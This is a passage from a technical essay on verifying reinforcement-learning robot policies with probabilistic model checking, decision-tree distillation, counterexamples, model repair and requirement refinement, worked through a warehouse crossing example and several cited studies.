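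A single decision is the easiest thing to check. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, whose network must never pick "forward", whatever the sensor noise within a stated range. General-purpose network verifiers can check this without a model of the surroundings, although the running time of exact verifiers can grow exponentially with network size. But the risk over a whole mission depends on hundreds of successive decisions, lost messages and slipping wheels. To compute it, engineers have to combine the network with a model of the robots and their surroundings. They can query the network in every state of the model, sample runs, or convert the network into a form that a model checker can read.

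### Querying the network in every state

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that checks a policy using only the network's outputs. The tool starts in the initial state of the MDP, queries the network for an action, and adds every state to which this action can lead, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until there are no more to add. The result is the Markov chain that the policy produces, and Storm computes the collision probability as it would for a hand-written policy. This probability is exact for this network in this model, apart from small numerical errors, regardless of how many layers the network has.

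The chain can be much smaller than the MDP, because it leaves out everything the policy never does. For one taxi policy, Gross and colleagues got a chain of 252 states from an MDP with 8,576. But the reduction depends on the task. In another of their tests, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent and the obstacles can each be in any of 100 cells, which makes one million combinations, and the chain contains all of them. The policy only reduces the number of transitions, from 119 million to 29 million. This was enough for the check to run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, which could not hold the full MDP. An 11 × 11 grid also worked, but at 12 × 12, with three million states, the check failed. Building the chain took most of the time, 52 minutes for the 10 × 10 grid compared with four minutes for the check itself.

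The guarantee covers only the states that the policy reaches from the chosen start until the formula is decided. Gross checked six taxi networks, and all of them completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross extended the task to three jobs, the probability of success stayed at 1 for four networks but was 0 for the other two. The first check could not have revealed this, because it ended with the second job.

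If a network picks an action that is impossible in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. Unless the robot's software does the same, the chain describes a different controller from the one the robot runs.

A policy can be optimal in the model but work for the wrong reasons. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) examined a policy with the highest survival probability the model allows. The policy relied mostly on the doses a patient had already received rather than on how the patient's condition was changing, so it may do badly on patients who differ from those in the data.

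*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) checks agents that take turns by adding a variable for whose turn it is and sending each query to that agent's network. Three agents collecting coins on a 4 × 4 grid collided with probability 0.36. Gross trained them only to test the method, so this result is weak evidence of how safe learned teams usually are. In a simple game, the method worked with 100 agents, while a check of the full MDP ran out of memory at 24. But the method had not finished checking a complete battle between two Pokémon players after 24 hours.

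The same idea should work for A and B, which don't take turns at the crossing, if the program queries both networks in each joint state and combines their outputs into one joint action. The joint state then has to contain every input to either network, including messages.

### Networks that choose at random

Many learned policies choose their actions at random. A network might ask for the crossing with probability 0.999 and drive in unannounced with probability 0.001. The original COOL-MC simply follows the likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead keep every action that the network might choose and weight its outcomes by the probability of the choice:

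P(s → s′) = Σ π(a | s) × P(s → s′ under a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network picks action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions.

Suppose that driving in unannounced ends in a collision half the time and is otherwise harmless. The equation for *edge* in the three-state chain then becomes

x = 0.999 × (0.5x + 0.001) + 0.001 × 0.5,

which gives x = 0.0030 and a mission risk of 5.8%. A check that follows only the likeliest action leaves out the unannounced entries and gives the old figure of 3.9%.

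The error can be far larger. In a climbing game that Gross and Spieker tested, the policy's most likely actions never led to a collision, but the real policy led to one with probability 1. Their formula had no time limit, so even very rare bad moves can raise the collision probability to 1.

Keeping all the actions makes the chain bigger. In a grid world with two obstacles, the number of states rose from 625 to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. The collision probability was 0.84 either way, but nobody could have known in advance that the two results would match.

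### Networks with a memory

Querying the network state by state works only if its choice depends on the current state alone. Robots that see only part of their surroundings often use *recurrent* networks, which have a memory, a list of numbers called the *hidden state* that changes at every step. In principle, the hidden state can become part of the model's state, like the memory needed for the rule that B goes first if A went first last time. That memory has only two possible values, but a hidden state consists of real numbers and can be different for almost every history, so the chain quickly becomes too large to build.

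In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate the share of hidden states possible for a given observation that would make the network choose a bad action. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which means no efficient method is known. They therefore train a classifier to recognise hidden states that can occur, sample from those, and estimate the share with a stated error and confidence. For a team, they report the highest share among the robots.

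This helps find dangerous situations, but it doesn't measure mission risk. It leaves out how often each situation occurs, and two robots can collide because of two decisions that would each have been harmless alone.

### Sampling runs

Engineers can also check a policy by sampling, without building the chain. They run the team through whole missions in the model or a simulator and count the crashes, which is called *statistical model checking*. The method works with recurrent networks and continuous positions, and it needs almost no memory because it stores only the current run. The number of joint states doesn't matter, so checking a team of seven robots with 10^14 joint states is feasible.

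The result is an interval with a confidence level. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever the true value is. Many existing tools don't meet this standard. For example, the textbook formula takes the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. After 100 runs without a crash, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives a risk of exactly 0%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which the paper recommends, runs from 0 to 3.6% for the same data. This is the exact interval used earlier for two collisions in 1,000 encounters.

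Another common mistake is to check the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. This breaks the guarantee even if the interval is sound, because its width depends on the results so far.

Sampling needs many runs when the risk is small, since halving the error takes about four times as many. It also needs a fixed policy for every agent. If B belongs to another company, someone has to decide what B does in each run, and no number of runs can establish the worst that B could do. Even so, Manganaris and colleagues expect work on realistic robots to move toward sampling, accepting weaker guarantees in order to handle larger systems.

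### Copying the network into a decision tree

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the nearest robot within two cells?", that ends in an action. Each path translates easily into a PRISM command with a condition. Each question in an ordinary tree compares a single input with a single number, whereas the boundary between two actions in a neural network can run at any angle through the space of inputs. This difference is one reason *VESPA* (2026) describes trees as easier to verify.

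The obvious way to copy the network is to record its decisions and fit a tree to them, but the tree's errors can compound. One small mistake can take the tree to a state that the network would never have visited. The recording has no example for that state, so the tree is likely to make another mistake there. In the sepsis study, Gross describes this problem as a weakness of imitation in general.

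*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which deals with this problem. *MAVIPER* (2022), which presents a version for several agents, explains how VIPER works. In each round, VIPER runs the latest tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds these actions to the data, and fits a new tree. It also gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would do a lot of harm.

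The model checker's result is exact for the tree, but it applies to the network only if the two behave alike. The share of matching decisions is a poor measure of this. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a robot crossing a frozen lake using a copied policy that is right in every state except one, where it steps into a hole. The copy is almost perfectly accurate but may still perform terribly. Conversely, two of Gross's taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still finished both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

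Copying the network into a tree also does not reduce the number of joint states. The tree is easier to read, but the team of drones has just as many possible positions.

### Farooq and Iqbal's drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) deals with that problem by checking the drones in pairs. Teams of three, five or seven drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 messages to the drones within a distance of 8. It can only sense targets within a distance of 2, so it depends on the others' messages. During training, the networks received rewards for captures and a penalty for each collision.

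Farooq and Iqbal write that they don't query the networks directly because COOL-MC only works for single agents. The work on turn-taking agents shows that this claim is too broad. But Farooq and Iqbal's networks came from a recurrent training method, and if they have memory, that alone would be a good enough reason not to query them directly.

**Features.** A decision tree that used the drones' raw observations, 14 numbers such as position and velocity, matched the network's decisions only 78.2% of the time. So Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 candidate features for the tree to use. With spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the match rose to 89.4%. Adding message features raised it to 94.7%, and adding task features, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%.

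For each drone, they fitted a decision tree to 100,000 decisions from 1,000 simulated missions. A tree for the five-drone team contains about 1,800 questions, of which at most 15 are needed to reach an action. The five-drone trees matched the learned policy on 97.9% of 20,000 decisions kept out of the fitting. The match was 98.2% for three drones and 96.8% for seven. Each tree was fitted once, without VIPER's repeated rounds, so the data may lack examples of states that the tree reaches but the policy does not.

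To translate the tree to PRISM, every question in it has to become a condition on the model's variables that uses only whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". Some features depend on earlier time steps, so the model also stores each drone's last five moves.

The tree sometimes groups states in which the network would choose different actions. To allow for this, the drone in the model takes the tree's action with a probability measured on the held-out decisions, and otherwise takes another action at random. This probability averages 0.94. Without these random deviations, the collision probability would be 0.25% instead of 0.3%.

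The grid is deterministic. The probabilities come from the random starting positions, the random deviations and the estimated behaviour of the other drones, so the collision probability does not account for gusts of wind or motor failures.

**Pairs.** Any collision involves at least two drones, so Farooq and Iqbal use the same bound as for the seven warehouse robots:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

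The sum has 10 terms for five drones and 21 for seven. Each pair also reacts to the drones around it, which the model represents as a random process. Farooq and Iqbal used another 1,000 simulated missions to estimate how a drone moves in each of 48 situations, defined by the region of the grid, the number of neighbours and the distance to them.

With three drones, the joint model could also be checked. It gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% for the sum over pairs, so the sum overestimated the risk by only 0.02 percentage points.

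The whole check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and 3 hours and 46 minutes for seven. From three drones to seven, the number of pairs grows sevenfold and the time about twelvefold. Farooq and Iqbal expect that teams of more than seven or eight will need another method, such as checking nearby drones together in groups.

### The results

The five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions and compared six of the results. The table shows these six, the other two safety requirements, and the other requirement the team failed.

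| Requirement | Limit | Trees, model checker | Networks, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% ± 0.09 |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% ± 0.26 |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% ± 0.29 |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | not compared |
| Team always stays connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | not compared |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% ± 0.25 |
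| All three targets captured | at least 50% | **43.8%** | **48.2%** ± 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% ± 0.68 |
| Drones take different roles | at least 75% | **68.8%** | not compared |

The failure to capture all three targets is real, since the networks also miss the 50% limit in simulation. (Farooq and Iqbal also give these networks a task success rate of 73.8%, which must measure something else.) The other failure is less certain. It concerns the requirement that, at some time, one drone is more than twice as far from its target as another, which Farooq and Iqbal take as a sign that the drones have specialised. The trees fall 6.2 points short, but a good part of this shortfall could come from copying the networks, since the trees scored 3.7 points lower than the networks on coordinated capture.

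One of the 16 passes looks too easy. As printed, the formula for sharing discoveries requires only that "if a drone has found a target, the team will learn of it" holds at some time with probability at least 0.85. That statement is automatically true before any drone has found a target, so nearly every mission satisfies the formula at the first step. The formula P≥0.99 [F safe] at the crossing has the same mistake.

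The way the drones communicate affects how easy they are to check. Farooq and Iqbal repeated the procedure with two other network types, which exchange lists of real numbers instead of one of 128 codes. These teams were almost as good at the task, but the trees matched them only 86.3% and 84.7% of the time. They met 14 and 13 requirements, and the checks took around three hours instead of 52 minutes. A designer who knows that somebody will have to verify the policy might therefore choose coded messages.

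### From the trees to the networks

Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound that connects the trees' result to the networks. Imagine a network and its tree flying the same mission, with the same starting positions and the same random events. They do exactly the same thing until their first disagreement. If they disagree on a share ε of decisions, the probability of any disagreement within H steps is at most H × ε. In the worst case, every disagreement leads to a crash. So

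network's risk ≤ tree's risk + H × ε.

With the numbers for five drones, the right-hand side is

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2.

A probability can never be more than 1, so this bound rules out nothing. Farooq and Iqbal say so themselves and call it "vacuous".

The trees match their networks on 97.9% of decisions, so in a mission of 200 steps, each drone's tree disagrees with its network about 4.2 times on average. To keep the bound below 1%, ε would have to be at most 0.007 / 200 = 0.000035, or one disagreement in more than 28,000 decisions, but the trees disagree about once in 48. Growing the trees to a depth of 20 only raised the match to 98.3%, so bigger trees are unlikely to close the gap.

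The bound is extremely pessimistic because most disagreements don't cause a crash. Farooq and Iqbal address this with a simulation, in which the trees and the networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety requirements they compared. All three differences fall outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Farooq and Iqbal write that they lie within them. The difference for collisions is only slightly too large, at 0.1 against a margin of 0.09, but the difference for keeping a distance is 0.6, about twice the margin of 0.29. The trees look worse than the networks in each case, so the error here is on the cautious side, but the method doesn't guarantee this for another team of robots.

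The paper also reports that 7% of the disagreements happen when another drone is within two cells. To judge whether that is low, we need to know how much of their time the drones spend that close together. If it is 2%, the trees are less accurate near other drones than elsewhere.

For collisions, the simulation is better evidence about the networks than the trees are, because it doesn't rely on trees, pairs or estimated neighbours. A rate of 0.2% in 10,000 missions means about 20 collisions, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.12% to 0.31%, well below 1%. This result depends on the simulator and the random starting positions, but so does the result for the trees.

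The trees still have other uses. An engineer can trace the paths that end near a collision, which Farooq and Iqbal say involve only 8 to 15 questions, and can repeat the check for different starting positions without fitting new trees. The trees could also control the drones directly. This would remove the need for any transfer from tree to network, although the team would probably capture all three targets less often.

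### Errors in the sum over pairs

Even for the trees, 0.3% is an estimate, because it relies on the 48 estimated situations. Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair. For seven drones, this adds up to

21 × 0.08 = 1.68 percentage points.

The paper's claim that the total would still be well below the 1% limit is wrong. For seven drones, the sum over pairs is 0.41%, and adding 1.68 percentage points gives 2.09%, more than twice the limit. For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3% + 10 × 0.08% = 1.1%, which is also above the limit.

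This worst case is probably much too pessimistic. The 0.08 is how much the team's collision figure changed when Farooq and Iqbal used only half of the calibration missions. If 0.08 is the error of the whole sum, there is no reason to multiply it by 21, and the total for seven drones would be about 0.49%. But a single test doesn't establish an upper limit on the error. The simulation of seven drones gave 0.38%, which is close to the 0.41% from the pairs and supports that figure better than the worst-case calculation does.

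For ten drones, Farooq and Iqbal assume a risk of about 0.03% per pair. The 45 pairs add up to 1.35%, which they describe as approaching the 1% limit, though 1.35% exceeds it. The sum is only an upper bound on the risk, so the check would be inconclusive and wouldn't show that ten drones are unsafe.

As a remedy, they propose replacing the estimated probabilities with intervals, as described for the crossing. They expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below the limit, and to take two to three times as long. This would be a considerable improvement, but with a separate 99% interval for each of 48 situations, the guaranteed confidence that all the intervals are right is only 52%. The intervals also would not resolve the disagreements between the trees and the networks.

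To explain the drones' failure to specialise, Farooq and Iqbal traced the relevant decisions through the tree. The most common questions there concern the distance to the nearest target (27%) and the number of drones within radio range (18%), and none concerns which drone is responsible for which target. They suggest adding such a feature, which they note would require retraining, but they don't report doing this or checking the team again. The study therefore goes through the cycle only once, ending with a diagnosis and a proposed repair. It does not show whether the repair would raise the 68.8% above 75% or how it would affect the 0.3%.

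## Finding why a check failed and refining the model

The check on the crossing gives only a mission risk of 3.9%, which is above the 1% limit. Engineers can reject the policy on that basis, but they can't tell from the number what to fix. An ordinary model checker returns a trace of the fault along with its verdict. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013) point out in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* that a probabilistic check doesn't produce such evidence as a by-product, so a separate algorithm has to look for it.

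### From one bad path to a set of them

The simplest way for a mission to fail is a collision at the first encounter. This path has a probability of 0.2%, which is within the 1% that the requirement allows. The path in which A and B get through the first encounter and collide at the second (0.1996%) is also within the limit, as is each of the other 18 paths.

A *probabilistic counterexample* is therefore a set of paths that all end in the bad event and whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Adding them is valid because the paths exclude one another: a mission that ended at the first encounter never reaches the second. At the crossing, the path that ends in a collision at encounter n has probability

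0.998^(n−1) × 0.002.

The five most likely paths add up to 1 − 0.998^5 = 0.996%, just under the limit. A sixth path brings the total to 1.19%, so the smallest counterexample has six paths.

The first six encounters are no more dangerous than the rest. Their paths are slightly more likely only because the robots have to survive the early encounters to reach the later ones. Any six of the 20 paths add up to at least 1.16%, so there are 38,760 counterexamples of the same size. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) breaks such ties by choosing the *most indicative* counterexample, the one with the fewest paths and, among those, the highest total probability. This is a sensible default, but here it doesn't help identify the cause.

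If the policy hasn't been chosen yet, all the paths in the set have to come from the same policy. The probabilities of paths from different policies can't be added together, because the robots can follow only one policy in a mission.

To find the likeliest paths, a program can give each transition with probability p a length of −log p. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path to *collision* is the likeliest. The program finds the shortest path, then the second shortest, and so on until the paths' total probability exceeds the limit. This is the *k shortest paths* method. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) also mentions a variant that limits the number of transitions, which suits a formula with a time limit.

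### When the set is too large to read

The smallest counterexample has only six paths because each encounter counts as one step. In the three-state chain, the two radio requests clash half the time and the robots ask again. If the paths record every clash, a collision at the first encounter can happen without a clash (probability 0.001), after one clash (0.0005), after two (0.00025), and so on. The mission risk is still 3.9%, but the smallest counterexample now has 1,070 paths. That is too many to read in practice, and reading them would reveal little because they differ mainly in how often the requests clashed.

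Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, work out how bad this can get for a simple loop. Suppose that each round of the loop leads to the bad state with probability ε and otherwise starts over. Showing that the total probability exceeds 1 − δ takes at least

log δ / log(1 − ε)

paths. With ε = 0.001 and a limit of 99%, that is 4,603. If the requirement is that the probability stays below 1, no finite set of paths can refute it, even though the true probability is exactly 1.

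A *critical subsystem* is a part of the model that exceeds the limit by itself, even if every path that leaves it counts as safe. Using one avoids listing paths. For the crossing, seven states are enough: *collision* and a copy of *edge* for each of the first six encounters. The risk within these states is 1.19%, and the clashes appear as one loop at each copy of *edge*.

Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) proved in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* that finding the smallest subsystem is NP-complete even for Markov chains without loops, so no fast method is known for large cases. Their exact computations often ran out of time, so they also developed heuristics that find a small subsystem but not necessarily the smallest. *SWITSS* (2020) presents a tool that offers both exact and heuristic methods.

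A critical subsystem can be much smaller than the model and still be too large to read. Wimmer and colleagues found a critical subsystem of 121 states in a wireless network model with 6,063 states, and one of only 7 states in another with 28,597. But in an Ethernet model with 7,958 states, the smallest they found in ten minutes had 1,769.

They therefore look for the smallest set of PRISM commands, rather than states, that breaks the limit. To fix the model, engineers must change at least one of these commands. As a test, they planted a bug in a protocol in which processes flip coins and move a shared counter up or down. With the coin biased to show 0 in 80% of flips, the probability that the protocol finishes with all coins at 0 rose from 0.56 to 0.9999. The smallest set of commands that broke a limit of 0.5 did not include the one that raises the counter, which suggested that the fault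 lay in the coin flip. This format is useful for a robot team because each command belongs to a particular robot, so the result might be "B's rule for a lost message" instead of a list of the robots' combined positions.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

A counterexample locates the risk in the model, but the same six paths could have any of four causes.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
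|---|---|---|
| No policy can pass | Compute the lowest risk that any policy can achieve while still doing the task | It is above the limit |
| The policy is bad | Change its actions in the states of the counterexample and recompute | The risk falls and the task still succeeds |
| The model merges unlike situations | Replay the paths in a finer simulator | Some replays of the same path crash and others don't |
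| The probabilities are wrong | Compare the transitions with logs, and recheck at both ends of their intervals | The logs disagree, or the verdict changes |

**The best achievable risk** is Pmin, restricted to policies that also make the deliveries. Computing it takes one run of the model checker, so it makes sense to run this test first. Even if the result is above the limit, the model may be wrong, so engineers should go through the last two tests before they order new brakes.

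*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) gives a small example in which the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.21. One policy reaches it with probability 0.36, and another, which picks its actions at random, with probability 0.25. The best policy achieves 0.16, so the requirement is feasible and the failures come from the two policies.

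The example also shows that testing one change at a time can miss a fix that requires two. The policy makes two choices in a row, and each leads one step closer to the bad state with probability 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the action chosen. The worst policy has a risk of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Correcting either choice alone lowers the risk to 0.24, which still fails, while correcting both lowers it to 0.16, which passes. It is safer to replace the actions in all the counterexample's states at once with those of the best policy, and then find out which replacements mattered.

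A path in the crossing model might be "both robots ask, a message gets lost, both drive in". An engineer can force this sequence in a simulator that includes racks, sight lines and braking distances, and vary everything the model leaves out. If the robots crash in some replays and stop in time in others, *edge* merges situations that the model should keep apart. If they never crash, the path may exist only in the model.

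A check can fail because a probability in the model is wrong, but not every uncertain probability can explain a failure. If requests at the crossing clash with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of exactly 0.5, the mission risk lies between 3.3% and 4.9%. The policy fails throughout that range, so measuring the clashes more precisely would not change the result. But the team would pass if the probability that a lost message sends both robots into the crossing were 0.00025 instead of 0.001, so this is the probability to measure.

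Logs that leave out failures can mislead engineers. Zhou and Li describe an expert whose policy enters an unsafe area of a grid with probability 24.6%, yet all 10,000 of the expert's recorded demonstrations were safe. If the runs had been independent and unselected, about 2,460 should have been unsafe. Zhou and Li give the likely explanation that people tend to demonstrate only what works. A program that learned from these recordings produced a policy with a risk of 82.6%. Their remedy is to let the program also learn from the model checker's counterexamples. Before comparing a model with the warehouse's logs, engineers should ask whether anyone deletes aborted missions.

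### Splitting the state responsible

Suppose that the replays show a pattern. In 80% of encounters, A and B have a clear view of each other and always brake in time. In the other 20%, a rack hides them from each other, and these blind encounters end in a collision with probability 0.01. The average is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002,

the figure used so far. The crossing model had merged the two kinds of encounter by averaging them.

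Chadha and Viswanathan merge states differently, keeping the separate behaviours as alternatives. This lets them extend counterexample-guided refinement, used earlier for the traffic light, to MDPs, so a program can decide which states to split.

1. **Abstract.** Merge the clear and blind encounters into one state with two possible behaviours, one with risk 0 and one with risk 0.01. In the merged model, the choice between them is free, although in the detailed model it is left to chance.
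2. **Check.** In the worst case, all 20 encounters are blind, and the mission risk is 1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2%. A pass would have carried over to the detailed model, as with the traffic light, but the check fails.
3. **Test whether the counterexample is real.** For each merged state, list the detailed states it stands for, and cross out those that can't do what the counterexample requires. A clear encounter can't end in a collision, so only the blind one remains. But the counterexample needs every approach to the crossing to lead to a blind encounter, and in the detailed model only 20% do. No detailed state matches the approach, so the counterexample is spurious.
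4. **Split.** Separate the clear encounters from the blind ones.
5. **Repeat.** The risk is now 3.9%. The check still fails, but this time the counterexample also exists in the detailed model.

Chadha and Viswanathan show that a spurious counterexample can survive a split in a narrower form. They guarantee only that each round eliminates at least one way of matching it to the model. Their counterexamples are small MDPs instead of sets of paths, because some PCTL requirements have no counterexample that is a set of paths, or even a Markov chain. To find one, the program deletes transitions one at a time and keeps each deletion if the remaining MDP still breaks the limit. This is fast, but the result depends on the order of the deletions.

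In step 3, a counterexample is "real" if it exists in the detailed model. The method does not check it against the warehouse itself, so if the detailed model omits the rack, the program cannot find the blind encounters. Somebody has to find them by replaying paths or walking down the aisle.

The split at the crossing leaves the total risk at 3.9% because nothing about the robots has changed. But the counterexample is now more useful because all of its paths, 14 instead of six, end in a blind encounter. The policy can also treat the two kinds of encounter differently. The robots can now slow down only at the blind encounters, about four per mission, instead of at all 20, and the team passes if the risk at each one falls from 0.01 to about 0.0025. This only works if A and B can tell that an encounter is blind, for example from a map of the racks. Otherwise the policy in the model relies on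 information that the robots don't have.

Splitting a state leaves less data for each estimate. Suppose again that the 0.002 came from two collisions in 1,000 simulated encounters, and that both collisions were blind. Even if the view made no difference, both would be blind 4% of the time by chance. The estimate for blind encounters now comes from two collisions in about 200, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12% to 3.6%. The "no risk" estimate for clear encounters comes from about 800 without a collision. That is compatible with a risk of up to 0.46% per encounter, or 7% over the 16 clear encounters of a mission. So a split suggested by a few crashes needs new simulations before anyone relies on its estimates.

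### Repairing the model's probabilities

*Model repair* takes a Markov chain that violates a requirement and looks for new transition probabilities that would satisfy it, leaving the rest of the chain unchanged. Češka and colleagues trace the problem to 2011. A common version assigns a penalty to each change and looks for the repair with the lowest total penalty.

At the crossing, each encounter has a risk of c / (1 − q), where q is the probability that the requests clash and c is the probability that a lost message sends both robots in. At present, q = 0.5 and c = 0.001. Reducing c to 0.00025 lowers the risk per encounter to 0.0005 and the mission risk to 0.995%, just under the limit. This repair moves only 0.00075 of probability from *collision* to *clear*. Reducing the clashes alone isn't enough, because even with q = 0 the mission risk would be 1.98%.

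This tiny change in the model means eliminating three out of four of these failures in the warehouse, and nobody has changed the radio yet. The result is best treated as a target for the engineers. They might, for example, program the robots to enter only after receiving a reply, and then measure c again. It takes about 12,000 requests without a failure to be 95% confident that c is at most 0.00025. The mathematically smallest change may also be the most expensive, which is a good reason to base the costs on what each change would take in practice.

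A repair program should be allowed to change only probabilities that the engineers can influence. If nobody controls the visitors, for example, lowering the probability that they walk into the crossing only makes the model wrong.

Later versions of model repair also add or delete transitions. Češka and colleagues let engineers write a PRISM program with "holes", each with a finite list of options. Their method then searches for a combination of options that meets the requirement. Because the number of combinations is finite, the search can also prove that none of them works. It can rule out many combinations at once by checking a coarse model that represents them all. If the lowest risk in that model is above the limit, all of those combinations fail.

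Deleting an action from the model is valid only if something in the robot blocks that action, such as an interlock that keeps the wheels locked until permission arrives. For example, the network that drives in unannounced with probability 0.001 raised the mission risk from 3.9% to 5.8%. If an engineer deletes this action only from the model, the computed risk drops back to 3.9%, but the network on the robot still chooses the action as often as before. If an interlock does block the action, the model has to include what the robot does instead, and the engineer has to check the delivery requirement again, because a blocked robot may wait forever. Lost messages have to stay in the model because an interlock can't prevent chance events.

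### Refining a large model only where needed

Each split makes the model larger, so it would help to spend computing time only on the parts that need it. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) presents SHARP, an extension of PRISM that does this without merging any states. SHARP divides the model into blocks and runs value iteration in each block separately, holding the values just outside the block fixed. It solves a block again when these border values change by more than a set amount, and divides a block further if the values inside it differ widely, for example near a goal.

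The main test was a warehouse grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, or about a million states. With a single wall in the warehouse, SHARP took 39 seconds to find the policy most likely to reach the goal, compared with 47 for the fastest PRISM method. It took 65 seconds to find the policy with the fewest expected steps, compared with 113 for PRISM, but used 18 GB of memory compared with PRISM's 5.4. SHARP solved a model of 16 tasks in sequence in about half the time that PRISM's standard value iteration took. But it was about 100 times slower on a model of a wireless protocol, because the parts of the protocol share variables and the border values keep changing.

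Little of the speedup came from refinement. On the warehouse with a single wall, the fastest settings divided the grid into 64 blocks at the start and never divided them again. To show a benefit from refinement, Evangelidis and colleagues had to choose blocks that didn't match the walls and limit the number of iterations. In that setup, the error was 21.6% without enough refinement and 0.04% with a third level of blocks.

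The accuracy guarantee is also weak at the settings they used. For the probability of reaching the goal, the error is at most

(ε + η) / α,

where ε is the tolerance within a block, η is the largest remaining mismatch at the borders, and α is the lowest probability that a step ends the run. With ε = 0.000001, α = 0.0005 and the largest η that the settings allow, 0.001, the bound is about 2, which says nothing about a probability. The measured differences from PRISM were far smaller, less than one in a million on a grid with a quarter as many cells. But for a safety limit of 1%, I would want a much lower η or a final check with interval iteration.

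The larger problem for teams is that this warehouse contains only one robot. Two robots on the same grid would have about 10^12 joint states, and SHARP keeps all of them. A team that negotiates by radio may also resemble the wireless protocol more than the open warehouse floor, though nobody has tested SHARP on one.

### Changing the requirement

The requirement can also be too coarse. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes AutoSpec, a program that rewrites a requirement when a learner fails to meet it. Every run that satisfies the new requirement must also satisfy the old one, so a fixed policy is never more likely to satisfy the new one. Any improvement has to come from a better policy, which the learner finds because the new requirement gives it more guidance.

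AutoSpec divides a task into stages, each with a starting region, a target region and an area to avoid. It looks for a stage that fails too often and tries four changes in order:

- It removes the parts of the target that the robot never reached, and adds places where runs failed to the area to avoid. In one test, the target included a room with no way out, and this change raised success from 15% to 85%.
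- It adds a waypoint halfway along the successful runs. On a long route, success rose from 20% to 90%.
- It limits the starting region to places from which the robot succeeded, which raised success from 40% to 80%.
- It looks for a detour through another stage's region, for cases where the direct path is blocked.

On randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, the learner reached the goal in about 20% of attempts without AutoSpec and about 60% with it, still well short of the 99% threshold that Ambadkar and colleagues had set for each stage. AutoSpec increased the average training time from 240 to 390 seconds. It needs some successful runs to work from, so it could not refine three stages that never succeeded with a second learning algorithm, which spread its practice over all the stages at once.

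Shrinking the starting region makes the requirement stricter only if the region lies in the middle of a task, because the previous stage must then deliver the robot to the smaller region. If the mission begins there, the robot may still start in one of the excluded places, and the 80% applies only to the favourable starts. At the crossing, excluding missions that begin with A stranded halfway down an aisle would likewise improve the figure without preventing any power cuts.

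Engineers sometimes have good reasons to adopt a requirement that doesn't imply the old one. For example, the formula for the crossing might count near misses as collisions, while the hazard analysis covers only contact. Correcting the formula is legitimate because the correction would be right even if the team had passed. It would not be legitimate to raise the limit from 1% to 4% because the team's risk is 3.9%.

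Some ways of loosening a safety requirement are harder to notice. If the warehouse operator redefines a mission as five encounters instead of 20, the risk per mission is 0.996% and the same policy passes. But the robots then carry out four times as many missions and have just as many collisions. To keep the requirement equally strict, the limit per mission would have to fall to about 0.25%.

The person responsible for the hazard analysis, not the person whose policy failed, should approve such changes to the formula. It also helps to check both the rejected policy and its replacement against the old and new formulas, and to report all four results. If the rejected policy passes the new formula, the new wording alone changed the verdict and needs its own justification.

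## Changing the policy and checking it again

After the split, all of the risk at the crossing lies in the blind encounters, where a rack hides A and B from each other. Suppose the engineers add a rule for these encounters: A stops at the edge and B goes first. This lowers the risk at a blind encounter from 0.01 to 0.001. Averaged over clear and blind encounters, the risk is now 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, so the mission risk is

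1 − 0.9998^20 = 0.004, or 0.4%,

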